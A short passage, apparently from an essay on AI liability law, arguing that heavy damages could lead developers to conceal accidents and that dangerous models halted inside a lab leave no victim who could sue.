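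Damages on this scale would give developers a strong reason to conceal accidents. A victim who has lost money has an equally strong reason to expose them, so the proposal works best for accidents that injure somebody outside the company. If a developer stops a dangerous model inside the laboratory, there is no victim who could sue. Developers might report fewer of these incidents if they feared the reports would be used as evidence in a later case.
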